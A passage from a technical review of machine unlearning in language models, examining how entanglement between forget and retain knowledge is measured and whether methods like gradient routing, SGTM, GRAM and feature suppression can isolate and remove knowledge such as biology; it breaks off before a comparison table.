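There is still reason to expect location to matter more for recovery than for the trade-off. An edit that reverses the planted change leaves nothing for later training to uncover, while an edit that cancels its effect elsewhere leaves the change in place. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related argument that, for unlearned models in general, the total distance the weights have moved is a poor guide to resistance, because a large edit may fall on weights that matter for the retain set, and a small edit to weights critical for the forget set may hold. The paper proposes a score based on which weights changed, so that developers could predict resistance without running an attack.

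### Is planted knowledge typical?

Unlike ordinary training, planting confines a fact to weights the experimenters chose. A model might spread a naturally learned fact over many more weights, or store it in several places that can each supply the answer. In that case, an oracle mask might have to be so large that it protected little, or might not exist.

Both teams tried to limit the problem. Lee and colleagues chose 10% of the value vectors because the model then learned the facts roughly as well as it did when all its weights could change. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to ordinary training. In LACUNA, the models memorised noticeably fewer details with masks than without, so the restriction changed how they learned.

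The stage at which a model learns a fact may matter too. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, built a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata and found that unlearning affects knowledge from pretraining differently from knowledge added by later fine-tuning. TOFU's facts about fictitious authors are of the second kind. The facts LACUNA added through continued pretraining are closer to the first, but the models still learned them after nearly everything else.

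Boglioni and colleagues doubt that ordinary models always store memories in a small set of weights. For sensitive data, they suggest confining the memories to chosen weights during training, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does with selective gradient masking. A developer who does this knows from the start where the memories are stored.

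## How is entanglement between target knowledge and general knowledge measured?

Researchers measure entanglement by comparing a model's representations, gradients or circuits for forget and retain examples, or by counting links between facts in the source text. Unlearning tends to damage retained facts more when their representations lie close to those of the forget set. But most of the evidence comes from coarse comparisons between groups, and for one score the correlation changes sign when the unlearning method changes.

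In Lee and colleagues' oracle test, the weights where the target knowledge was planted apparently also supported retained knowledge. This entanglement could explain why editing the right location helped so little.

### Distance between representations

A model turns each example into a vector, so the forget set and the retain set become two clouds of points. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score that compares the spread of each cloud with the distance between them. They worked with image classifiers and took the vectors just before the final classification layer. The variance entanglement score is

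(V_R + V_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)

where μ_R and μ_F are the means of the retain and forget points, μ is the mean of all the points together, and V_R and V_F are the average squared distances of the points from their own group's mean. A higher score means more entanglement.

If the forget points are at 1 and 3 on a line and the retain points are at −1 and −3, the group means are 2 and −2 and the overall mean is 0. Every point is 1 away from its group's mean, so the numerator is 1 + 1 = 2. The denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4, which gives a score of 0.5. If each group then moves one unit towards the other, the forget points are at 0 and 2, the retain points are at 0 and −2, and the group means are 1 and −1. The numerator is still 2, but the denominator falls to ½(1 + 1) = 1, so halving the distance between the means quadruples the score to 2.

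The score uses only means and spreads, so it can miss other differences between the groups. It also depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. When the retain set is far larger than the forget set, the overall mean is close to the retain mean, and the score is about half what it would be for equally sized sets with the same group means and spreads.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a similarity that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

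MMD² = (average k within the forget set) + (average k within the retain set) − 2 · (average k between the sets)

The 2-Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the points in one group would have to move to match the other group. For points on a line, one sorts both groups, pairs the points in order and averages the squared differences. The sliced version projects high-dimensional vectors onto many random lines and averages the results. For both measures, higher values mean less entanglement. The table shows all three measures for the example, using the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), and adds a case where one group surrounds the other.

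| Forget points | Retain points | Variance score | MMD² | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | −1, −3 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| 0, 2 | 0, −2 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| −3, 3 | −1, 1 | Infinite | 0.93 | 4 |

In the last row, the groups have the same mean, so the variance score indicates complete entanglement, even though distance from zero separates them. The other two measures still show a clear difference.

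Wybitul and colleagues applied all three measures to language models. They averaged the final-layer vectors at every token of a text and scaled the result to length 1. Absolute values are not comparable between different pairs of topics, so a developer can't judge from a score of 2.0 alone whether unlearning will be difficult. The researchers therefore reported only the logarithm of the ratio between each value and its value in a baseline model. For example, if the variance score falls from 2.0 in the baseline model to 0.5, the log ratio is −1.39.

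### Does the variance score predict difficulty?

To test their score, Zhao and colleagues ranked training images by their distance from the overall mean and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images gave the lowest entanglement. They measured success by

(1 − g_F) · (1 − g_R) · (1 − g_T)

where each g is the gap in accuracy between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set, on forget, retain and test images respectively. Gaps of 10, 5 and 2 percentage points give 0.84.

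Every unlearning method that Zhao and colleagues tried did worse on high-entanglement sets than on low-entanglement ones. SalUn and another method that trains on wrong labels did especially badly. The researchers suggest that teaching a model the wrong label for one image also changes its answers for retained images with similar vectors.

The table shows how the forget sets differed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Memorisation here means how much more often a model classifies an image correctly when that image was in its training data.

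| Dataset | Measure | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Variance score | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMD | 0.0515 | 0.0407 | 0.0284 |
| CIFAR-10 | Memorisation | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Variance score | 964 | 2,831 | 3,877 |
| CIFAR-100 | MMD | 0.018927 | 0.018921 | 0.018914 |
| CIFAR-100 | Memorisation | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The two entanglement measures rank the sets in the same order but give different sizes for the gaps between them. On CIFAR-100, the variance score quadrupled while MMD fell by less than 0.1%.

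Memorisation is a bigger problem for the test. Zhao and colleagues found that heavily memorised images are harder to unlearn with most methods. The highly entangled sets were also the most memorised, so memorisation may explain some of their extra difficulty. When they grouped the CIFAR-10 images by memorisation, the variance scores ranged from 14,737 to 32,786, and the most memorised group had the lowest score. The score seems to work better for comparing forget sets built the same way than as a general scale of difficulty.

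### Which retained facts suffer?

Researchers compare individual examples to find which facts are at risk, since a score for a whole retain set can't show this. They often use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built an unlearning benchmark from public databases that store facts as links between things. They computed each retained question's average cosine similarity to the forget questions and compared the extremes after unlearning:

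| Quarter of retained questions | Average similarity | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the forget set | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Most similar to the forget set | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The ten-point gap suggests that unlearning does more damage to more similar facts, but Dahal and colleagues report these probabilities only after unlearning, so the more similar questions may have been harder for the model to begin with. The probability also may not fall steadily as similarity rises. In a separate comparison of unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, the probability averaged 0.852 over all the retained questions after unlearning with their own method, NEDS. If the quartile figures come from the same run, the middle half of the questions must have averaged about 0.90, which is higher than the least similar quarter.

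There is a theoretical reason to expect nearby facts to change. Let zᵢ be the representation of a forget question and zⱼ that of a retained one. Dahal and colleagues show that, to a first approximation,

‖Δzⱼ‖ ≥ ‖Δzᵢ‖ − L · ‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖ · ‖Δθ‖

where Δ marks the change caused by unlearning, θ stands for the weights, and L limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary between nearby representations. If the forget representation moves by 4 and L · ‖Δθ‖ is 2, a retained representation at a distance of 0.5 has to move by at least 3. At a distance of 2 or more, the formula guarantees nothing. Dahal and colleagues also use it to argue that distant facts are fairly safe, but a lower limit on movement can't establish that. A representation can also move without changing the answer.

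Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured how much unlearning changed the wording of the model's answer to each retained example. Answers changed more for examples closer to the forget set in representation space. This comparison is better suited to measuring damage than probabilities taken only after unlearning, because each example has its own baseline.

They then used the distances to protect the examples most at risk. They ranked the retain set from nearest to farthest and sampled each example during training in proportion to

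w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank/(α·N))

where N is the number of retain examples, α is the share that gets extra weight and β sets how much. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.2 and β = 2, the 50th nearest has a weight of 2.5 and the 500th has a weight of 1.

Xu and colleagues added this weighting to two versions of their reinforcement-learning method and tested them on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting what a model knows about 200 famous people. Accuracy on facts neighbouring the target rose from 61.6% to 67.7% in one version and from 65.3% to 71.1% in the other, while forgetting changed by half a point or less. The distances therefore seem useful for deciding which examples to protect. The order of the examples by distance also stayed almost the same during training, with a rank correlation of 0.998, so it didn't need to be recomputed.

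*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning* (2025) applies a similar idea to the forget set, using each example's similarity to the retain set to decide how strongly to unlearn that example.

### Do the gradients conflict?

Similar representations don't determine what a change to particular weights will do. Gradients give a more direct prediction. Let f be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, and r the gradient on the retain set. Gradient ascent under a mask m raises the forget loss by changing each weight i by

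Δθᵢ = η · mᵢ · fᵢ

For a small step, the change in the retain loss is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its retain gradient:

change in L_retain ≈ Σ rᵢ · Δθᵢ = η · Σ mᵢ · fᵢ · rᵢ

This is η times the inner product of the two gradients over the unfrozen weights. A positive value predicts damage to retention, and a negative value predicts improvement. By the same argument, the forget loss rises by η · Σ mᵢ · fᵢ². Dividing the first sum by the second gives the predicted damage per unit of forgetting.

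Suppose a model has two weights and the forget gradient is (2, 1). The table pairs this gradient with two possible retain gradients, then shows how the first pair changes when a mask freezes one weight.

| Retain gradient | Weights free to change | Rise in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | Both | 5η | 0 |
| (2, 1) | Both | 5η | 5η |
| (1, −2) | First only | 4η | 2η |
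| (1, −2) | Second only | η | −2η |

All the gradients in the table have length √5, so the gradient-ratio rule for choosing layers, which compares only lengths, would give both pairs a score of 1. But a small step does no first-order damage to the retain set for one pair, while for the other it damages the retain set as much as the forget set.

The third row shows how a mask can make things worse. When both weights can change, the harm from changing the first cancels the benefit from changing the second. If the mask freezes the second weight, only the harm remains.

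Adding a retain loss changes the effect of entanglement. If the objective gives the forget and retain gradients equal weight, the step is η(f − r). For the second pair, f − r is zero, so the model doesn't change and keeps both the retained knowledge and the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

The inner product can miss damage to retained knowledge. A well-trained model is often near a minimum of its retain loss, where r, and therefore the inner product, is close to zero whatever the forget set contains. Damage then depends mainly on the next term in the expansion, ½ · Δθᵀ H Δθ, where H describes the curvature of the retain loss. If the curvature is 10 for both weights and they don't interact, a step with η = 0.1 adds 0.25 to the retain loss even when the inner product is zero.

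Averaging can also hide damage. If two retained examples have the gradients (2, 1) and (−2, −1), their average is zero, but the step in the earlier example raises the loss on the first by 5η and lowers it on the second by 5η. Taking a separate inner product for each retained example avoids this but requires more computation.

The derivation is sound for one small step, but unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change between them. Xu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Dolgova and Stich linking collateral damage to the similarity between retained examples and the forget subspace, but Xu and colleagues use representations in their own measurements. Masks built by comparing forget and retain gradients at the start of unlearning have had mixed results against random masks, so the initial gradients are probably a limited guide to the whole run.

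### Shared circuits and difficulty

Another way to measure entanglement is to find one circuit for the forget set and one for the retain set, then count the connections they share. If the forget circuit has 100 connections, the retain circuit has 80, and 30 belong to both, the overlap is 30 of 150 distinct connections, or 0.20. CLUE uses a related comparison to find the components that both circuits need. The overlap depends on how important a connection must be to count as part of a circuit, since a low threshold produces large circuits, which will overlap a good deal by chance.

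Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use circuits to predict how difficult an example will be to forget:

1. They run an optimisation that includes trial unlearning and picks out a small set of examples that the model forgets easily and another set that it continues to remember. They repeat this five times and keep the examples chosen every time.
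2. They find the circuit in the original model for each of these two sets. To score the connections, they use a version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between two inputs.
3. They find the circuit for a new example and compute its similarity to the easy circuit, s_E, and to the hard circuit, s_H.

The circuit-guided difficulty score is

(1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

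The score runs from 0 for an example that matches the easy circuit to 1 for one that matches the hard circuit. If an example's similarity is 0.8 to the easy circuit (s_E) and 0.4 to the hard circuit (s_H), its score is (1 − 0.8)/((1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.4)) = 0.25.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, then ran four unlearning methods with the same settings on both. UNDIAL is another published unlearning method. Higher numbers are better in every column.

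| Method | Forgetting, easy set | Forgetting, hard set | Retention, easy set | Retention, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50.4 | 33.2 | 78.8 | 73.5 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 35.7 | 77.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 47.9 | 56.8 | 55.1 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 | 55.6 |

Every method did worse at both forgetting and retention on the hard sets. This is good evidence that the score measures real difficulty, because weaker unlearning alone would normally leave more of the retained knowledge intact. But the average gap was 17.4 points for forgetting and only 3.7 for retention, so the score predicts whether the target knowledge will persist much better than it predicts damage to other knowledge.

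The score also doesn't use the retain set's circuit, so it can't show whether an example is hard to forget because it shares components with retained knowledge or for some other reason. Cheng and colleagues found that examples that were easy to forget relied on shorter paths in earlier parts of the model, while hard ones used longer paths closer to the output.

The score is described as available before unlearning. This is true for a new example once the two reference circuits exist, but producing those circuits requires trial unlearning. The choice of loss for the trials affects the score somewhat, as scores based on gradient difference and on UNDIAL correlated at 0.76.

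### Links between facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measure entanglement without looking inside the model. They draw a graph that links people, places and things mentioned together in the source text. The graph for the Harry Potter books has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, and a second graph covers US senators from 2000 to 2010. Their main score for a prompt is

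Σ freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n)

summed over the entities n in the prompt. Here freq(n) is the number of times the prompt mentions n, and hops(n) is the number of links from n to the nearest of a set of prominent entities. A prompt that names Harry once, and a minor character two links away once, scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

They compared the score with how often four models, with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, recalled the right answer. Before unlearning, the correlations ranged from +0.39 to +0.51, so the models recalled well-connected facts more often. The sign after unlearning depended on the method:

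- After WHP (named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*), which trains the model to continue the forget-set text with generic wording, the correlations ranged from +0.16 to +0.33.
- After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set, they ranged from −0.14 to −0.25.

The sign was the same for all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP suppresses the answers but leaves the routes to them intact, so well-connected facts still leak most. Gradient ascent may repeatedly change the weights that well-connected facts share and damage those facts most. A single entanglement score therefore can't generally rank facts by how well they will survive unlearning. The correlations are also fairly weak, since even −0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variation in recall.

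To test for a causal effect, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score while asking for the same fact, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompts | WHP | Gradient ascent with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low score | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0.13 to 0.04 |
| Lower a high score | 0.74 to 0.12 | 0.37 to 0.62 |

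All four changes match the direction the correlations predict, but the starting values fit less well. After gradient ascent, the high-scoring prompts began with more correct answers than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), although the correlation is negative. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, yet produced more correct answers than direct questions in all eight gradient-ascent comparisons. Naming another character also gives the model an extra clue, so the rewriting changes more than the position of a fact in the graph.

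These results concern links among the facts to be forgotten and whether those facts leak. They don't show whether unlearning damages well-connected retained facts more than other retained facts.

### What the measures miss

Measured entanglement depends on the layer and token position. The vector at the last token of "Joe Montana" is the same whether the words that follow ask about his sport or his birthplace, so the similarity there is exactly 1 at every layer. By the end of the prompt, the vectors for the two questions may be different. Measuring at the final layer of the last token could therefore make the facts look easy to separate, even though editing the early MLPs at the name would affect both.

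Averaging over tokens can hide the part of a text that matters. If the vectors for two 200-token passages differ at only one position, averaging shrinks that difference to 1/200 of its size. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the model's predictions at the few tokens that state the fact, such as "Carrie" in a sentence naming Stephen King's first published novel. An average over the whole text may mainly reflect the text's subject and style.

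Measured entanglement also depends on the retain set. Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts whose answers were more than three links away from the forgotten answer, such as Einstein's birthplace when the target was his Nobel Prize. Only 1.6% of retain-forget question pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8. On these facts, NEDS lowered Llama-3-8B's retention score only from 0.728 to 0.698. On RWKU, which tests closer neighbours, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7% to 57.7%. The two tests differ in more than distance, because NEDS protected neighbouring facts during training on the first benchmark but used general-ability questions as its retain set on the second. Still, a low entanglement score for one retain set is weak evidence about knowledge outside it.

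*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* treats retained examples that are closely related to the forget set separately from other retained examples. Its method first raises the forget loss while protecting the less related examples, then adjusts the gradients to limit damage to the closely related ones.

Some overlap comes from the content itself. Knowing how a virus enters a cell can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. If the forget set and the retain set both contain that fact, its representations and gradients will be the same for both sets in any model, so no mask can make the model forget the fact for one set and keep it for the other. A high entanglement score doesn't distinguish this case from one where a model processes two separable facts with the same weights. Different training might separate those two facts, but when both sets contain the same fact, someone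 has to decide whether the model should know it at all.

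## Does entanglement cause the damage, and can training prevent it?

Entanglement probably causes some of the damage. In the one experiment that changed the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same, less entangled models lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Training can reduce entanglement, but it somewhat weakens other knowledge, and the developer has to choose the unlearning target in advance.

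Most other evidence is less direct. Xu and colleagues compared retained examples within one model, but the examples close to the forget set may also differ from the rest in other ways. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) changed the unlearning method by adding a loss term that pushes forget-set representations away from the others. In one test with SimNPO on news articles, the term cut the entanglement score by 88% without harming retained performance. But a new loss term can change much more than entanglement. A more direct test requires models that differ in entanglement before unlearning starts.

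### Reserving weights for one subject

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which weights learn from which text. The training step looks like the masked update used in unlearning, except that the mask now depends on the example x:

θ ← θ − η (m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x, θ))

Before training, the developer reserves a small set of weights for the target subject. During training, a mask makes text on that subject change mainly those weights, and the developer deletes those weights at the end. LACUNA used masks of the same general kind to plant personal details.

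Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Igor Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking (SGTM), which blocks the gradients of the weights themselves in every layer. With biology as the target, SGTM handles three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Prediction (forward pass) | Weights that learn |
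|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Uses all weights | Reserved weights only |
| Confirmed as not biology | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | All weights |

The training in the second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little harm to its knowledge of other subjects. Training on this text doesn't change the reserved weights because their activations are zero.

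### How unlabelled text reaches the reserved weights

The third row looks like a leak, since biology in unlabelled text can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the reserved weights absorb most of it anyway:

1. Labelled text on viruses teaches the reserved weights features that help predict words about viruses.
2. When an unlabelled article mentions a virus, those features are already active and improve the prediction.
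3. The remaining error is smaller, so the other weights have less reason to learn the same thing.

In one test, they trained a model with 700 million parameters and masked gradients only for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "genome" and "influenza". Deleting the reserved part at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary web text even more than on virology text, so they repaired the model with a little general training. They then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on web text was only 0.032 higher. Excluding the 20 tokens from the measurement reduced the virology increase only to 0.171, so the reserved part had learned more than how to predict those tokens.

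Shilov and colleagues measured the leak directly by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved some weights for Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The edited model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of their effect had ended up in the other weights. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

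Shilov and colleagues got less clear results when they checked the mechanism. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the other weights. They suggest that the direction of those gradients may matter more than their size.

### What happens when the reserved weights are deleted?

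For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They also trained two models for comparison, one without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science (the strict filter).

Each result is reported as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less training.

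| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved neighbouring subjects better than the strict filter. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology as SGTM and did far less damage to neighbouring subjects. The argument for SGTM therefore applies mainly where labels are poor and even a small amount of missed text is dangerous.

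The removal also withstood retraining, and relearning biology after SGTM was about as slow as learning it after filtering. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens after SGTM, 85 million after the weak filter and 92 million after the strict filter, but only 13 million after RMU.

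A generally weaker model might also relearn biology more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models, stopping their training early, when their general loss matched the SGTM model's. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

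SGTM succeeded partly because the model never learned much biology. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, so its reserved weights had not stored the subject well. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer blocked gradients, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. That version comes closer to storing knowledge in weights that can be deleted, but the deletion removes somewhat less.

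These models are tiny by current standards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a successor called GRAM on models with up to five billion parameters. GRAM adds a separate module to each MLP layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. At every model size, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, though the largest sizes had only one training run each.

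GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. With GRAM, the model was as capable on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues instead used SGTM to create models that differed in entanglement, so they kept the reserved weights. They then applied ordinary unlearning methods to all the models.

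Six models with 254 million parameters each were trained on the same Wikipedia text. Training used SGTM for the final 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of steps, depending on the model. Mixing SGTM steps in from the start would have separated biology strongly even at a low share, because of absorption.

Biology and other subjects grew further apart as the share of SGTM rose, according to the variance entanglement score and the team's two other distance measures. The largest jump came between 40% and 60%, so the six models formed two clusters of three. General and neighbouring subjects also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much, even though SGTM had treated them alike. Unlabelled biology in articles on medicine or chemistry may explain this second separation.

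They then ran three unlearning methods on every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology and, in this version, also trains on general text.
- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on general text while pushing the weights away from their original values. It doesn't use the biology text at all.
- RMU uses its default layers, 5 to 7.

WDR minimises

(loss on general text) − λ · √(average of (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²)

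where θ₀ᵢ is the original value of weight i. The square root measures how far a typical weight has moved, so a larger λ rewards larger changes.

For each method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds and drew a trade-off curve for every model. They compared the curves at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table compares the most entangled model with the least entangled ones.

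| Method | Damage to general knowledge in the most entangled model | Order of the curves | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | Two clear clusters | Same clusters, about 4 times as high |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as high | As expected, but error ranges overlap | As expected, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | As expected, except for the 20% model | No clear order |

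The damage from RMU was about a hundredth of the damage from WDR, so reducing it fourfold prevents little further damage. Differences between curves are also hard to measure at that scale, which may be why RMU gave no clear order on neighbouring subjects. Choosing RMU over WDR reduced damage far more in absolute terms than reducing entanglement did.

### Is entanglement really the cause?

All six models had the same forget and retain data, and each method ran with the same settings on all of them. The different results must therefore come from the models, not from the data or settings, which earlier studies couldn't rule out. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement, and at least two of these could have affected the results.

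The first is how well the models knew biology. The model trained entirely with SGTM used the same settings as the Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues, which had learned biology poorly even before deletion. Wybitul and colleagues measured each rise in loss from the model's own starting point, so the same rise may leave different amounts of knowledge behind. For example, if a model that never saw biology has a loss of 3.6, a rise of 0.4 leaves some knowledge in a model that starts at 3.0 but none in a model that starts at 3.2. Unlearning could be harder in the second model, because a larger share of its knowledge must be removed, or easier, if poorly learned knowledge is fragile.

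SGTM both concentrates biology in the reserved weights and separates it from other subjects, and concentration alone might help. Lee and colleagues' oracle test offers some evidence against this, because knowing the right weights didn't help when retained answers apparently depended on them too. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the trade-off improved without any mask based on location. Together, the results suggest that separation matters more than location, although the models and tasks were very different.

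The sample is also small. The five seeds apply to the unlearning runs, and there is only one trained model for each share of SGTM. The models fall into two clusters of three, so the experiment mostly compares a more entangled group with a less entangled one and can't establish how much damage a given increase in entanglement causes. The 20% model illustrates the problem, because under RMU it did about as well as the least entangled models despite its high measured entanglement.

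A useful control would apply SGTM to a random 3.7% of articles, the same share of the text as biology. That model would go through the same kind of masked training, but biology would stay entangled with everything else. If unlearning biology damaged this model as much as it damages the ordinary one, entanglement would be a much more convincing explanation. Training several models at each share would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

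Even with these gaps, the experiment is better evidence of a causal effect than correlations within a single model. The effect had the same direction for three quite different unlearning methods. Under WGA, it was large and also appeared on neighbouring subjects, which the methods had not used as retain data.

### The limit may be in the model

RMU changed the same three layers in all six models, so layer choice can't explain why its damage to general knowledge varied fourfold. How well editing those layers could remove the target knowledge while preserving general knowledge depended on the model.

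Entanglement could explain why elaborate selection rules have gained so little over random masks. If biology and general knowledge share most of their structure, every mask large enough to remove biology will also affect general knowledge, and a better rule can only choose among masks that do damage. If a model stored the two separately, a correct mask might work very well, but even an unmasked method would do less damage.

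Wybitul and colleagues didn't test masks, which limit unlearning to a subset of the weights. They could unlearn each model again while changing only its reserved weights, then compare the result with a random mask of the same size. If editing the reserved weights worked clearly better in the separated models but not in the ordinary one, the choice of weights would matter only after training had isolated the knowledge. A developer could then measure entanglement first and skip the search for a mask when entanglement is high.

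Cloud and colleagues note that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. Such dependence may partly explain SGTM's 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes GRAM, warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its production models when it published the results in July 2026.

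### Choosing the target in advance

SGTM and GRAM require the developer to choose the subjects before training and label at least some of the text. This is feasible for virology or cyberattacks, which developers already know they may want to restrict. It is much harder for privacy and copyright, because nobody knows during training which people or publishers will later ask for deletion. For those requests, the developer has to work with whatever entanglement the finished model has.

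Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to isolate knowledge after training. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that hazardous text uses most often relative to general text, and weakens the originals.
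2. It continues training, so that hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. It deletes the copies.
4. It applies a light version of RMU to remove what remains.

On Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP biosecurity score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%, so the copies held some of the hazardous knowledge. But the RMU step then lowered the score much more, to 29.6%. It seems possible to separate knowledge that a model has already mixed together, but only partly.

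Jin and colleagues also trained the models further on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material. On Qwen3.5, the biosecurity score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. However, they restored the copied experts before this training and deleted them again afterwards, so the copies could absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise have gone into the rest of the model. The public version doesn't include those experts. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can keep training a model before releasing it, but not how well the released model would resist a relearning attack.

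## Is it better to choose directions than parameters?

In several tests, choosing directions protected general knowledge better than RMU's edits to fixed layers, and two of the methods also made forgetting harder to reverse. But choosing directions still requires a search, and only one experiment compared the chosen directions with random ones.

If a neuron is used for both a hazardous fact and a harmless one, a mask works poorly whether it allows edits to the neuron or freezes it. The two facts may still be separable, because a model can represent them with different combinations of the same neurons.

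### Two concepts on the same two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model represents smallpox as (0.6, 0.8) and chess as (0.8, −0.6). Both concepts use both neurons, so switching off either neuron damages both. But the two directions are perpendicular. To remove smallpox alone, an engineer can subtract from each activation h its component along the smallpox direction d:

h − (h · d) d

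For smallpox, h · d is 1, and nothing remains. For chess, h · d is zero, and nothing changes.

Only two perpendicular directions fit in two dimensions. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the same two neurons also represent vaccines, as (1, 0). Removing the smallpox direction turns this into (0.64, −0.48), which is 0.8 times the chess vector, so the model would represent vaccines as chess. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller.

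A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. For an activation h it computes

a = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂a + b₂

where σ sets most entries of a to zero. Each remaining entry gives the amount of one direction, called a feature, in the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of a)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation from as few features as it can. Given the activation (1.2, 1.6), a good autoencoder for the example would report two units of smallpox and nothing else.

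### Training the weights to suppress features

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, used autoencoders that others had already trained for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their method has four steps:

1. It runs the forget and retain texts through the model and counts the tokens on which each feature is active.
2. It takes the k features with the largest surplus of forget-set tokens.
3. It drops any feature whose total activation on the forget set is less than three times its total on the retain set.
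4. It trains LoRA adapters to lower the remaining features' activations on forget-set text, while a retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

The table compares CRISP with RMU on WMDP. Related knowledge means school and college questions in biology or computer science.

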